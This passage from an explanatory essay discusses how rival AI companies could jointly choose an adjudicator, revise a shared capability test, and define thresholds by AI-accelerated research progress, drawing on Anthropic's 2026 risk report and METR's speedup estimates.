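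Alder and Birch also have to choose the adjudicator. Marcus and Brundage require mutual agreement, so either side can stall by withholding it. Alder and Birch could instead each name one judge and let those two pick a third. If they missed a deadline, an outside body would make the appointment. Publishing each judge's past employers, grants and shareholdings would reveal most attempts to appoint a friend of one company.

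The government has encouraged rivals to adopt common arrangements. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors would examine safety practices, so a shared test of general ability would need a separate agreement. At least two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, already share an evaluator, METR, which works inside both.

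### Changing the test

Any test will need changes as people find faults in it and AI systems catch up with it. A company has a reason to claim a fault if its rival is about to pass, and to deny one if it has trained for the current version. Alder and Birch should publish each proposed change with the latest scores of the company proposing it, which would make either motive fairly easy to see.

When a test is revised, Aguilera Briones asks separately whether old results still mean something and who had the power to make the revision. ARC Prize handled the second question well when it replaced its first benchmark with ARC-AGI-2, because it versioned the change and explained it publicly. But the new puzzles were harder, so nobody could compare scores across the two versions. To avoid this, the adjudicator can test the same few systems and the same people on both versions, and work out which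 new score corresponds to the old pass mark. Revisions should apply only to systems that a company submits afterward.

Other people may come to rely on the test too. Alder and Birch can rewrite their contract whenever both agree, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, but a government that had copied the test into a regulation would have no say in the change. Aguilera Briones worries most about this. The 19 Latin American countries in one regional index produce about 6.6% of world output and receive about 1.12% of global AI investment, so they mostly use definitions that other people wrote. He wants them to be able to examine a borrowed test, dispute it and refuse an update, which takes some expertise but no data centres. He doesn't think each country needs its own test.

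### Thresholds defined by an effect

Companies could also measure AI's effects instead of comparing it with people. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which depends on how much faster AI is improving, so no one has to decide who counts as a typical professional. A doubling in the speed of progress will also matter even if existing benchmarks stop being useful.

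This speedup is hard to measure. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company's overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

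The available data can't settle a difference of 0.03. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate, based on benchmark scores, as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Alder and Birch can shrink their margin by buying more tasks, but nobody can rerun Anthropic's past year without AI for comparison.

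The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have brought it to 1.8 times the old rate. A threshold of twice the old rate would then be met only if the test counts all of the acceleration, not just the part that AI caused.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this because the threshold covers a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. This is sensible for a safety measure, since precautions that start after the speed-up may be too late.

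A test that depends on a company's own forecast would be a poor basis for a deal between rivals. The company that knows most about the speed-up also makes the forecast, and it could bring a payment forward or delay it by changing that forecast. Alder could ask Birch for the evidence, but that evidence would show how Birch does its research, which is what Birch most wants to hide from Alder.
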